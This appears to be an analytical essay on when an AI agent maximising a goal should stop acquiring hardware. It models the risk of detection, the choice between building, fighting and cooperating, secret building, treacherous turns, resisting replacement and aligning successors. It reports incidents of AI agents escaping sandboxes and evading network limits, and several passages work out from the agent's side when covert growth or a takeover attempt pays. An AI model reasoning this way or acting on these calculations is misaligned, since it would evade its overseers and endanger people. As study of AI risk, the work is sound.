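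Bounded utility and a small constant risk together produce a best date to switch, although neither does alone. However small the risk is, it eventually outweighs what the agent can still gain by waiting. With the bounded utility above, the agent should switch after 14.6 years if the hazard rate is 1% a year, and after 30.2 years if it is one in a million.

The agent could also build and act at the same time. If it permanently assigns half its hardware to the goal, the rest still makes the stock grow faster than r, so its discounted total is infinite. A 10% share also gives an infinite total, so expected utility doesn't rank one share above the other. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle for such cases, which ranks one outcome above another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays there. By this standard, a 10% share overtakes a 50% share after about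 eight years, and a 1% share overtakes a 10% share after about 39. A smaller share is always better unless it is zero, which is the worst choice. There is again no best option, but this is much less worrying here, because an agent with any positive share achieves something throughout.

### When growth has to slow down

Hardware can't keep doubling forever. If a single chip doubled every year, there would be more than 10⁷⁸ chips within 260 years, and Pollock cites 10⁷⁸ as an estimate of the number of elementary particles in the universe. After using up nearby resources, an agent can grow only by spreading through space. It can't spread faster than light, so the volume it can reach grows as the cube of time.

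If its resources also grow as the cube of time, their growth rate is 3/t. This is 3% a year after a century and 1% a year after three centuries. Suppose the discount rate is 1% and the agent must choose between growing and acting. The value of switching at time t is now proportional to t³e^(−0.01t), which is highest when the growth rate has fallen to the discount rate:

3/t = r, so t = 3/r = 300 years

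If the agent keeps growing for another year in year 300, it gives up a year's output from all its resources and gets 1% more resources forever. At a discount rate of 1%, that gain is worth exactly one year's output, so year 300 is the best time to switch. Switching a century too early loses 19% of the best total, and switching a century too late loses 13%. In this case, a constant risk also shortens the wait. Adding a hazard rate of 1% a year to the discounting moves the best date from year 300 to year 150.

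A real agent's growth would be less regular. Bostrom expects spurts as an agent colonizes nearby planets, stars and galaxies, and slower growth while it fills the disc of the Milky Way. Eventually the accelerating expansion of the universe would put everything else out of reach. An agent with no discount rate might keep growing until then. If its resources never decayed, it could then wait another year without losing anything, like the agent with the button.

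Bostrom also considers an agent that discounts the future and whose growth is limited by the speed of light. He concludes that discounting never gives this agent a reason to stop expanding. Resources acquired 100 million years from now have almost no present value, but neither do the resources spent then on the probe that acquires them, because discounting shrinks the value of both by about the same factor. If a probe launched today would return resources worth 50 times those spent on it, so would a similar probe launched then.

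Bostrom's argument is compatible with switching after 300 years because it concerns a different choice. The agent in that calculation couldn't act while it grew, so it lost a year's output for each extra year of growth. Bostrom's agent gives up only the resources needed for one more probe, and it can use the rest to pursue its goal in the meantime. His argument therefore gives it a reason to keep acquiring resources, but not to postpone acting. It could devote nearly all its resources to its goal in year 300 and continue launching probes for millions of years.

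However, the delay between launching a probe and benefiting from it doesn't cancel out. Bostrom allows for this as a constant factor, but the factor can be enormous. At a discount rate of 1%, a 40-year journey to a neighboring star reduces the value of what the probe finds by a third. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, and a delay that long divides the value by e^25,000. No galaxy has enough resources to make up for that, so an agent with this discount rate might fill the Milky Way and stop there. If its discount rate were high enough, it might not find probes worth building at all, as Bostrom notes of technology in general.

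## Detection and resistance as a cost of growth

Bostrom's probes meet no opposition as they spread. But an agent that starts on Earth shares it with people, companies and governments that can see much of what it builds. An agent's *exposure* is the risk that its growth leads others to stop, limit or attack it. We measure this risk with the hazard rate h, which we can compare with the growth rate.

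### A risk that ends when building ends

Take the agent with a deadline T years away, whose hardware grows at a rate g while it builds. Suppose that it also risks losing everything, at a rate h per year, but only while it is building. Its chance of getting through t years of building is e^(−ht), so if it switches at time t its expected total is

aK₀e^((g − h)t) × (T − t)

This is the old formula with g − h in place of g. The total is highest when

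T − t = 1/(g − h)

so the agent should stop building 1/(g − h) years before the deadline instead of 1/g. If that is longer than the T years it has, it should never build at all, which happens when h is above g − 1/T. For an agent whose hardware doubles every year and whose deadline is ten years away, the threshold is 0.593, or about a 45% chance of loss per year.

| Chance of loss per year of building | Build for | Chance of getting through | Expected total, compared with acting at once |
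|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.6 years | 100% | 54 times |
| 10% (h = 0.1) | 8.3 years | 44% | 23 times |
| 18% (h = 0.2) | 8.0 years | 20% | 10 times |
| 26% (h = 0.3) | 7.5 years | 11% | 4.8 times |
| 33% (h = 0.4) | 6.6 years | 7% | 2.4 times |
| 39% (h = 0.5) | 4.8 years | 9% | 1.3 times |
| 45% or more | none | 100% | the same |

The risk reduces the agent's expected output far more than it shortens the time spent building. At h = 0.2, the agent loses four fifths of its expected output but stops building only seven months earlier. At h = 0.4, an agent that maximizes expected output accepts a 93% chance of ending up with nothing.

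A more cautious agent stops building sooner. If its utility is the square root of its total output, the last phase lasts 1/(g − 2h) years, as if the hazard rate were twice as high. Such an agent should not build at all if the chance of loss exceeds about 26% a year.

So far I have assumed that the danger ends when the agent stops building, even though its data centers remain. If the risk instead continues until the deadline whatever the agent does, it works like a discount rate, as it did without a deadline. At h = 0.5, the agent should then stop building 2.6 years before the deadline, rather than 5.2. The chance of loss has to reach about 50% a year, rather than 45%, to rule out building altogether. The agent therefore has less reason to stop growing if people would shut it down anyway than if they would leave it alone once it stopped.

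### When the risk depends on size

A constant hazard rate is not very realistic, since a small cluster of computers worries fewer people than a large one. Suppose the hazard rate is initially 1% a year and rises in proportion to the hardware. With the same ten-year deadline, the agent should stop building after about 5.5 years, when it has 47 times its original hardware. It has a 52% chance of getting that far, and its expected total is about 11 times what it would get by acting immediately.

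With a constant risk of 18% a year, an agent with no deadline still always prefers to wait another year. But if the risk rises with size as above, and results lose value at 10% a year, the agent should stop growing after 5.9 years, at about 59 times its original hardware. Beyond that point, the expected loss from waiting is greater than the gain from further growth.

Growth could also reduce the danger. Bostrom mentions that an agent could use extra resources for backup systems and perimeter defenses, so a very large agent might be safer than a medium-sized one. In that case the danger is greatest at intermediate sizes, which the agent has to grow through. If that takes three years at h = 0.4, the agent has a 30% chance of surviving, so growing is worthwhile only if the outcome is worth more than 3.3 times what the agent could have had by stopping short. Such an agent should either stay below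 the dangerous range or grow past it, and the worst plan is to stop inside it.

### How one company responded

None of these hazard rates comes from data. But AI companies have begun to stop their own systems, and one case from 2026 gives some idea of how detection leads to resistance.

On September 20, an AI agent in one of OpenAI's training runs was working on a search task that should have given it only an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, reports that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run, then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and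 all their tool use, until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1.

OpenAI decided not to restart the affected run, so it lost everything, as in the model. The company's other frontier models lost eleven days, although nobody had accused them of anything. For an agent with yearly doubling and a fixed deadline, losing eleven days reduces the best total by only about 2%. So most of what happened here looks more like a lower g than like h.

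Pauses add up if they recur. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause was OpenAI's second in three months and that the company expected to need more. If an agent that would otherwise double its computing power every year had to stop building for two weeks each quarter, it would build only 85% of the time, and its best total over ten years would drop from 543 times its first year's output to about 221 times.

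The response can also be fast. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures that require staff to pause a run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. EconoTimes reports that by November, OpenAI had a central system that could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

That is good evidence that people who notice an AI exceeding its limits will sometimes stop it, and stop others along with it, but much weaker evidence that they would stop an agent that is building data centers. OpenAI was halting its own models on its own machines, so it needed nobody's permission and faced no resistance. The agent had reached a chatbot but hadn't acquired any hardware. A government facing a foreign rival might be far less willing to stop an AI. As Condon notes, President Trump said that same week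 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The incident also raises a doubt about the model, because a hazard rate deters only agents that take it into account. According to 北京商报, OpenAI's training already penalized escapes of this kind, but the agent went ahead anyway. The penalty may have been too small, or the agent may never have weighed it as an expected-utility maximizer would.

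We also can't assume that somebody will notice. 北京商报 also reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had got out of their test environments. Two of the companies whose systems the models reached didn't know until Anthropic told them. Any estimate of h based on detected incidents will miss cases like these, at least until somebody reviews the records.

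### Act, build or cooperate

An agent that fears resistance can come to terms with the people who might resist, instead of acquiring more computing power despite them. Suppose it has three options, with invented numbers. It can act now, against opposition, with a 5% chance of achieving its goal. It can build first, which would give it a 60% chance of success if nobody stops it, but there is a 50% chance that somebody stops it before it finishes, so its overall chance is 30%. Or it can cooperate and accept a limited role, which it values at 35% of full success.

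On these numbers it should cooperate, but only just. The table changes them a few at a time.

| Change | Act now | Build first | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 30% | **35%** |
| Chance that others stop it falls to 40% | 5% | **36%** | 35% |
| Success after building rises to 75% | 5% | **37.5%** | 35% |
| Cooperation is worth only 25% | 5% | **30%** | 25% |
| Success from acting now rises to 40% | **40%** | 30% | 35% |
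| Others stop it 95% of the time, and cooperation is worth 4% | **5%** | 3% | 4% |

Building beats cooperating once the chance of being stopped falls below 42%. At h = 0.2, 3.5 years of building carries a 50% chance of being stopped, and 2.7 years carries a 42% chance, so an agent that needed 3.5 years would switch from cooperating to building if it could finish nine months sooner.

The value of building also depends on what happens to an agent that fails. In the table, such an agent gets nothing. If others only limited it and left it with a tenth of what it wanted, building would be worth 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%, the same as cooperating. A mild response to growth may well be right for other reasons, but it makes growth less risky for the agent.

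An agent's chance of success if it acts now depends on what counts as success. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which would let an AI dominate the world completely, from a major strategic advantage, which would let it pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An agent whose goal requires only a major advantage could have a much better chance today than one that needs a decisive advantage. Sotala uses the distinction to discuss how much damage an AI could do, but it applies equally to how long an AI has reason to wait.

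### Why a weaker agent is also less tempted

Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that an AI with a lower chance of winning a conflict with humanity also has less reason to start one, so the danger from an AI with a 10% chance of winning is less than a ninth of the danger from one with a 90% chance.

Whether the AI should fight or cooperate depends on its chance of winning and on how much it values winning, losing and cooperating. If winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and cooperating is worth 0.35, it should fight only if its chance of winning is above 35%. An AI with a 10% chance would cooperate, so the danger from it is zero, not 10%. Omohundro's drives are most alarming in an AI that is sure to win, and Shulman argues that we can't assume the danger falls in proportion to the AI's chance of winning.

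I find this argument convincing, but its conclusion depends entirely on the 0.35 figure, which in turn depends on how the agent's utility rises with its share of the available resources. The table below shows how large a guaranteed share an agent would need to prefer cooperation to a 30% chance of getting everything.

| The agent's utility is proportional to | Share that equals a 30% chance of everything |
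|---|---|
| the square of its share | 55% |
| its share | 30% |
| the square root of its share | 9% |
| the fourth root of its share | 0.8% |

It takes few resources to satisfy an agent of the last kind. Shulman suggests that if we can't build reliably safe AIs, we could at least build ones with such modest demands. He also suggests making credible commitments that would narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning.

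The agent that calculates decimals of pi has much less reason to cooperate. Its utility is proportional to the number of digits it produces, and hence roughly to its share of the hardware. If people would offer it at most the resources of one star, and victory would give it a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, then cooperation is worth one hundred-billionth as much as victory, and the agent should fight at practically any odds. In principle, people could offer it a large fraction of the galaxy, since they aren't using it, but each side would have to believe the other.

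Cooperation can also be temporary. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *Treacherous Turn* describes Bostrom's idea of an AI that cooperates while it is weak, because trade then gets it more than force would, and stops once it is strong enough to take what it wants. For such an agent, cooperating and building first are effectively the same option, and anyone considering a deal with it knows this.

### When a free upgrade makes its owner worse off

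Bostrom points out that extra information never hurts an ideal agent, provided the agent is not transparent to others. A hostage who has seen the kidnapper's face is in more danger than one who hasn't, and can't remove the danger by resolving to forget it. Hardware can hurt its owner in the same way, and political scientists explain why in their theories of war.

James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight, given that war is destructive and both sides could do better by agreeing at the outset to roughly the division the war would produce. One of his answers is that they may be unable to commit to the agreement. If one side is growing stronger, it will want to renegotiate later, so the other side may prefer to fight while it can still win. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), made large, rapid shifts in power central to this explanation.

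In a simple version, the computing agent is the rising side. The two sides are dividing something worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 units by fighting. The agent would currently win a fight 5% of the time, and it has a deal that gives it 10 units and the others 90. Somebody then offers the agent free hardware that would arrive next year and raise its chance of winning to 60%.

Once the hardware arrives, the agent could expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from a fight, so it would no longer settle for less than 50, leaving the others with 50 at most. The others can expect 95 − 10 = 85 if they attack today, so they attack. The agent can then expect 5 − 10 = −5 units instead of the 10 it was getting, so the free hardware has made it 15 units worse off. The others are also 5 units worse off than under the existing deal, which both sides would have preferred to keep.

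The agent could promise to go on accepting 10 units after the hardware arrives. But it would have no reason to keep the promise, and the others can work that out. In general, they attack when

p₂ − p₁ > c₁ + c₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the agent's chances of winning before and after it grows, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of fighting to each side as fractions of the total. In the example, 0.55 is greater than 0.20. If the hardware raised the agent's chance only to 20%, the agent could demand no more than the 10 units it already had, and the others would leave it alone.

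An owner who can stop the agent by giving an order may lose almost nothing by "fighting" it, so even modest growth could provoke a stop. In this respect, AI systems are in a weaker position than rising states, at least while the order works.

### Hidden building

Unlike Fearon's rising state, which grows whether it wants to or not, the agent can choose whether to grow. It should turn the hardware down if it can show everyone that it has done so, because it would then keep its 10 units. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro made this point about states in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, a state decides whether to arm. If its rival can see the decision, the threat of preventive war deters large and rapid arming, and peace holds. If the rival can't see it, war can break out, even against a state that wasn't arming. They apply the model to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

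The numbers above show how little suspicion this takes. Suppose the others can't tell whether the agent is building in secret. If it is, they will end up with 50 units at best. If it isn't, they keep 90. They get 85 by attacking. Waiting is better only if the chance that the agent is building is below one in eight:

50 × 1/8 + 90 × 7/8 = 85

At that level of suspicion, seven out of eight attacks would hit an innocent agent, so innocent agents have a strong reason to make themselves easy to inspect. The others can't just take an agent's word that it isn't building, because an agent that expects to get away with building would gain 40 units from it.

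Secrecy therefore lowers the chance that others detect an agent's growth, but raises the chance that they attack an agent that isn't growing. The hidden AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* benefits from the first effect. The second matters only if people are suspicious enough to act without proof. The OpenAI pause suggests that they may be, in a small way, since the company stopped every frontier run because of one.

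### Promises that others can believe

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) proposes that an AI could overcome the commitment problem by changing its goals and letting others see the change, an option that states and people don't have.

One example is a two-step game in which a person called Alice can play Nice or Mean, and an AI promises her a reward for playing Nice. Once she has played Nice, the AI would gain nothing by giving her the reward, so Alice expects none and plays Mean. Both end up worse off than if she had played Nice and received the reward. If the AI first rewrites its utility function to penalize breaking its promise heavily, and Alice can see this, she plays Nice. The AI then does better even by its original utility function.

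For an AI to change its utility function, it must expect the change to advance its original goal, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe the function at least partly. An agent that expected to become the most powerful being around within weeks would not care how others treat it, and Miller and colleagues accept that it would probably not make the change.

I think the third condition is the hard one. In the paper's opening story, a paperclip-maximizing AI adopts its programmers' wishes as part of its goal so that they won't turn it off. Much later, it worries that its former self may have planted a hidden mechanism to switch it back, and it uses considerable computing power to search for one. If the AI can't rule this out from the inside, its programmers are unlikely to be able to either.

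An agent could rely on a good reputation instead of changing its goals. People keep promises partly because they want others to trust them next time. But Miller and colleagues note that the gain from a single betrayal can be large enough to outweigh the value of future trust, and that an agent able to rewrite its goals is harder to trust. An agent about to become unstoppable would also have little future need for others' trust.

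Bostrom argues that agents normally have a strong reason to keep their final goals unchanged, because an agent that stops wanting paperclips will stop making them. He lists deals with others as one of the exceptions, since partners may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust. Omohundro suggested that an agent might also add a taste for revenge to its goals and let its opponents know, so that they would be afraid to attack. That would lower h once the change was in place, but it would give others a reason to act before then.

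In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein compare the default relationship between humans and advanced AIs to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does. They propose giving AIs basic rights to own property, make contracts and sue. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, with little to gain from betraying any one of them, and both would have a continuing stake in peace. Of the three options, the proposal raises the value of cooperating. It works best while neither side can win outright, because a right to sue is worth little against an opponent that can ignore the court. Humans would be in that position facing a singleton, as would an AI facing people who can switch it off and repeal the law.

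The rising party could be human. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* observes that catastrophic failures of cooperation could also occur among human actors with narrow but powerful AI tools. A government that sees a rival building enormous data centers faces the same choice as the others in the example, regardless of who or what will use them.

### The risks of waiting

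The arguments so far make growth look more dangerous, which favors stopping early or cooperating. But growing slowly or not at all also has risks. The agent's developer may replace it with a newer model or retrain it to want something else, and a rival may get ahead of it.

Bostrom points out that a software agent need not care about surviving as a particular program on a particular machine, as long as a successor pursues the same final goals. The pi calculator would have reason to welcome a faster successor that also calculated pi, but it would have reason to avoid being replaced by an agent with other goals or having its own goal changed.

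Suppose that building takes 3.5 years and that each year there is a one in three chance that the developer replaces the agent with one that doesn't pursue its goal. The value of building first then falls from 30% to about 7%, which is still better than the 5% from acting now. If the chance of replacement is above about 40% a year, acting now beats building. For acting now to beat cooperating too, the agent's prospects under cooperation would have to fall from 35% to below 5%. Cooperation that brings benefits from the first day would hold up better, since the agent would already have gained something before it was replaced.

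Rivals can give an agent reason either to keep growing or to stop and act. Bostrom describes a special case in which an agent with fairly unbounded goals is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. Such an agent would place a very high value on improving itself, and every month of caution would give a rival a chance to become superintelligent first. But if competing agents have already secured the resources within reach, a latecomer has nothing left to acquire and may as well use what it has. Bostrom admits that we don't fully understand how these strategic considerations work out when several powerful agents may exist.

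Delay is most dangerous to an agent that expects nothing from cooperation. If its developer is certain to replace it, and its goals will then count for nothing, a 5% chance of success is its best option. Poor odds discourage an agent only when it has something to lose, so Shulman's argument gives no protection here. A developer that wants an AI to accept being switched off therefore has a reason to leave it some chance of getting part of what it wants, and to promise this in a form the AI can check.

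## Losing control of what one builds

An agent that builds other AIs may be no better at controlling them than its own developer is at controlling it. More hardware helps the agent only if whatever runs on it works toward the agent's goal. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) built a model in which this control problem alone stops an AI from seizing the world's resources.

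### An AI that could take everything

Gans's model has no law. Anyone can take everything that a weaker agent owns, and people's power s runs from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. The people with power s own f(s) units of resources. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips starts with no power and no resources. It can raise its power to y by using up c(y) units, and further increases use up more and more. That leaves it with

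∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

units for making paperclips.

Power is useful to this AI only for getting materials. It should keep gaining power as long as the people it would overtake next own more than the increase would use up (f(s) > c′(s)). Gans's Proposition 2 implies that if this holds at every level of power, the AI takes everything. He also gives an alternative condition, but it holds only when this one does. Each increase uses up resources the AI has already taken, so it has to get its first resources without using any, perhaps by persuading people to help it.

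Suppose people own 100 units of resources in total, spread evenly across all levels of power, and c(s) = 30s². Gaining power brings in resources at a rate of 100 and uses them up at a rate of at most 60, so the AI takes all 100 units. It uses 30 to become powerful enough and makes paperclips from the other 70. If c(s) = 80s² instead, the two rates are equal at s = 0.625. The AI stops there with a net gain of 31.25 units, and the strongest three eighths of people keep what they own.

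### Why Gans expects the AI to hold back

So far the AI has acquired power directly. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialized goals, because specialists learn faster, and that gaining power requires an AI specialized in doing so.

According to Proposition 3, the paperclip AI would never switch on such a specialist. The specialist wants only power, so it would spend everything it had on getting more. It would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI, which has no power, and would take the paperclip AI's materials. Requiring the specialist to hand over any resources it didn't need would not help, because it would need them all. The paperclip AI would rather make a few paperclips than none, so it stays powerless and gets its materials by trade.

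Gans's AI would, however, switch on an AI that only does research. The research AI can't steal from it, and wouldn't create a power-seeking AI because it would then face the same danger itself. Proposition 3 thus rules out seizing resources, but Gans's AI can still acquire them by buying every computer that people will sell it.

An obvious objection is that the paperclip AI could give the specialist a better goal, such as collecting resources and handing them over. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure it had finished. If the paperclip AI might need it again, the specialist would refuse to switch itself off and might keep gathering power with steel that could have become paperclips. That seems plausible, but it shows only that the specialist would waste some of the steel, while Proposition 3 requires that it leave nothing.

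Without that certainty, the decision is a gamble. Suppose the AI can get 10 units by trade, 70 with the help of a loyal specialist, and nothing if the specialist turns out to be disloyal. If it maximizes the expected number of paperclips, it should switch the specialist on whenever the chance of loyalty is above one in seven. Gans in effect sets this chance to zero. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the opposite assumption, that the AI is strong enough to control any sub-agents. He does so because this is the harder case for his claim that even such an AI would often have reason to trade with people or leave them part of what they produce.

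### More machines for the same program

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) considers two of Gans's assumptions too strong, the one about specialists and the one that the AI can't solve the alignment problem (making an AI pursue the goals its maker intends). Salib's own argument that most AIs would have reason to avoid self-improvement doesn't depend on either assumption.

His main argument is that training often produces a different goal from the one it rewards. He cites an experiment in which a program was rewarded for opening chests in a world where keys were scarce. When the experimenters moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it then trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might find that casting works better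 and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI, which values bending, would have lost its metal to a rival.

This hardly applies to an agent that runs the same program on faster machines, because no training takes place that could change its goal. Salib himself calls this "relatively limited and low-risk". He objects that the agent might need to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that a mind running extremely fast might develop new priorities. The agent could avoid building a factory by renting computers. A change in priorities is a real possibility for an agent that keeps learning as it runs, but a faster chip won't change the goal of a program that calculates digits of pi.

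Eventually, one program can't use any more hardware, and the agent has to run copies of itself. The copies have exactly the same goal, but Salib points out that this can make them rivals. If the goal is "maximize the metal that I bend", every copy will try to get the metal for itself. He expects most AIs to have goals of this kind, because training has to reward a system for what it does itself.

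His own account of training gives some reason to doubt this. As long as only one AI is bending metal, "more bent metal" and "more metal bent by me" earn the same rewards, so training could produce either goal. The pi calculator can copy itself freely if it wants the digits to exist, but not if it wants to be the one that calculates them. Even in the second case, it could limit the danger by deleting each copy after a short task and preventing copies from copying themselves.

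### Learning to trust a successor

An agent that wants a more capable successor, and not just more of itself, has to solve the alignment problem. Salib asks in what order an AI will acquire three abilities: improving itself, recognizing that an improved AI could be a threat to it, and aligning an improved AI with its own goals. Three of the six possible orders lead to self-improvement at full speed. He thinks the most likely order is recognizing the threat, then self-improvement, then alignment, because almost anyone can understand the danger, few people can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that developed in this order would refuse to improve itself until it had learned to align its successors. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

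The agent could perhaps improve itself in small steps and restore a backup if its goals began to drift, but Salib, writing on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, argued that an agent whose goals had already changed would want to keep the new ones. An unchanged copy could control the backup, but it would have to notice the drift in a system more capable than itself. Existing proofs about goal preservation offer limited help. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that they concern idealized agents, and that it remains an open question how goals hold up when systems based on language models revise themselves many times.

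Today's AI systems show little sign of the caution Salib expects. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asked a model to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and then to improve the result. The model did both readily. The one it built was far weaker than itself, so this was a mild test, but harder tests may come soon. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI systems could soon design, build and train more capable successors.

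One explanation is that these systems don't guard their goals as a maximizer would. In the discussion of *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025), the commenter faul_sname observed that an AI agent told to speed up some code is very unlikely to ask whether the code will help train a competitor. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* raises another possibility, that an AI might regard its successors as a good enough proxy for its own values.

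### Restraint among rivals

Caution also achieves less if someone else will build the successor anyway. As faul_sname argued, if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a more capable successor, the one that doesn't care will build it.

Conitzer models this situation as a game between two sides, such as companies or countries. Each side gains 1 by starting a self-improving AI, and each such AI causes expected damage r to both sides. If the damage from two AIs adds up, a side should start one whenever r is below 1, whatever the other side does. When r is between 1/2 and 1, both sides start one even though both would prefer that neither did.

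But a second AI may not add to the damage, because it could be that all such AIs are disastrous or none are. In that case, if r is 1.5, a side that builds alone ends up with −0.5, so neither has a reason to go first. If the other side is building anyway, though, joining in improves a side's result from −1.5 to −0.5. Conitzer compares the two sides to neighbors who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Each should leave the candles unlit only if the other does. An AI that distrusts its potential successors is in the same position if other AIs, or its own developer, might build them instead.

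A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can be more careful. Bostrom suggests that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that could threaten it from within or make a breakup more destructive, just as a world government might avoid technologies that would help a rebellion. This is a reason to be more careful about which machines it builds than about how many. A billion processors that only calculate digits threaten it less than a single factory that can run, repair and copy itself.

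### Loyal copies that work badly together

A group of agents can also fail to achieve its goal even when every member is loyal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine that ran on the same model. In each team, a manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of the other agents. All nine could see the shared files, but they couldn't read each other's reasoning or, in the basic version, send each other messages.

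In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient.

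Teams of agents chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17, so a more capable model doesn't reliably make a better team.

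Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves a task to someone else, as bystanders often do when someone needs help. Team members were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task but only 16% in the news task, where the effect was not statistically significant. Both figures are also only correlational, because the experimenters assigned the teams but did not control whether people tested or tried to fix the program.

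Having members review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some teams. The most effective change was having the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one member the authority to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of single agents.

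These teams resemble copies of one agent in that all the members ran on the same model and none worked against the others. But each coder knew mainly about its own part of the job, whereas an agent that copied itself could give every copy its full memory and goal. The models had also learned in training to stay within their instructions, a habit that a maximizer would not have because it would care about the overall result. On the other hand, the copies would begin to know different things as soon as they separated, and a million copies would have far more gaps between their jobs than nine. The loss could therefore be much larger or smaller for a superintelligence, but having the same goal is not enough to make copies act as one agent would.

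### When the agent should wait and when it should stop

Suppose poor coordination makes twice as much hardware only 1.8 times as productive. For an agent whose utility is proportional to its output, that is as bad as a 10% chance that the new hardware turns against it and takes everything. If the agent's hardware doubles every year and its deadline is ten years away, either problem should make it stop building only about three months earlier. A 10% risk of being stopped by outsiders should have the same effect.

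An agent can reduce both problems. Better organization seems to deal with much of the coordination loss. Disloyalty is harder to fix, but even a long pause for research can be worthwhile. Suppose each year of building carries a 10% chance of losing everything to a disloyal successor, and the agent could eliminate this risk by putting all its hardware into alignment research for a while. With the same deadline, it should be willing to stop growing for up to 1.3 years to do so, or up to 3.4 years if the risk is 25% a year.

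If the agent can learn to align its successors in the time it has, the risk of disloyalty only delays expansion. If it can't, the risk may also limit expansion, depending on how much the agent still has to gain. An agent that already expects to achieve 80% of the best possible outcome should create a successor only if it is more than 80% sure the successor will be loyal, because a loyal successor could add at most the remaining 20%. The pi calculator has no best possible outcome. If each new generation doubles its output, it should go ahead whenever the chance of loyalty is above 50%. At 60% per generation, it would keep going through ten generations, even though the chance that the last one still wanted to calculate pi would be only 0.6%.

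## Whether cheap hardware means building never stops

Every reason to stop building discussed so far is a drawback of building, such as delay, lost materials, resistance or disloyal successors. Bostrom expects a singleton with mature technology to lose very little by building more. If he is right, such an agent might always find more hardware worth having, even if its goal is modest.

### The argument for endless acquisition

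His reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. With mature technology, an agent can get further resources at very little cost to its goal.
2. However much the agent already has, it can find some use for more, such as checking its work, improving its plans or strengthening its defenses.
3. Nothing else the agent could do with the resources it spends on acquisition would serve its goal better.
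4. The agent therefore keeps acquiring resources for as long as any are within reach.

The premise that the agent gives up little to get more hardware rests on self-reproducing probes, which are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves using whatever they find at their destination. The agent has to build and launch only one that works. If the number of probes doubles at every stop, 37 doublings give more than one probe for each of a hundred billion stars. The copies use up material, but the agent couldn't have reached that material without them, so it loses nothing by using it. The agent with a deadline did give something up, because every computer it used for building could have been calculating digits instead.

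To support the premise about uses, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have uses for more computers than it needs to run its mind and perhaps a virtual world, even if it lacked the desire for status, mates or influence that often leads people to gather wealth far beyond their needs. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter to build stronger defenses around the planet and computers that work out better ways of using it. The returns would fall steeply, but resources would also become much easier to acquire, and he concludes that the process "might well continue indefinitely".

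That conclusion requires costs to fall at least as fast as returns, and the probes could also endanger the planet. Suppose the agent expects to get 99.9% of everything it could want without them. All the resources in the galaxy can then add at most 0.1%, including any protection they provide against outside threats. If there is more than about one chance in a thousand that some descendant of the first probe will destroy the planet, the agent shouldn't launch. That risk is plausible when a hundred billion machines are copying themselves for millions of years, and Gans's paperclip AI doesn't switch on its specialist for a similar reason. The pi calculator has much more to gain, since every star it reaches lets it compute more digits.

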